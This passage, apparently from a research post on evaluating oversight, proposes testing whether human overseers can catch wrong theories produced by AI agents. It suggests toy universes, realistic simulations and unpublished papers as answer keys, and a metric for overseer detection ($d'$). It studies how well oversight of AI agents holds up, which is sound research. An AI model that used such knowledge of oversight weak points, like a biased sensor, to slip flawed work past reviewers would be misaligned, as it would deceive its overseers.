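If overseers can't reject wrong theories in a toy universe, where experiments are quick, instruments are reliable and the record is complete, researchers should be reluctant to trust the same method in a real laboratory. But the method could fail because the toy universe is so strange. A chemist who reads a surprising claim can compare it with decades of results and might see at once that it would violate the conservation of energy. In a world with altered laws, energy may not be conserved, and the chemist's knowledge could be useless or misleading. Before abandoning the method, researchers could try it in a simulation with ordinary physics and an obscure mechanism, with overseers who know the field.

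A success would show that the method works under the conditions of the test. The builder could then make those conditions harder one at a time, for example by limiting the samples, biasing a sensor or replacing the full record with a write-up. If overseers' $d'$ fell from 1.7 to 0.4 when the builder added the biased sensor, the method would depend heavily on accurate instruments, and researchers would know to check the instruments first.

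Testing transfer directly would require real research questions whose answers the overseers don't know. Kirgis and colleagues' approach could supply them. Researchers with unpublished papers would provide the questions, agents would try to answer them, and overseers who had already taken the toy-universe test would judge the answers. The researchers' findings would serve as the answer key, though it might be imperfect. If the overseers who did best in the toy universe also did best here, that would be evidence of transfer. Such a study would probably have to be small, since grading a single paper in depth can take an expert days.
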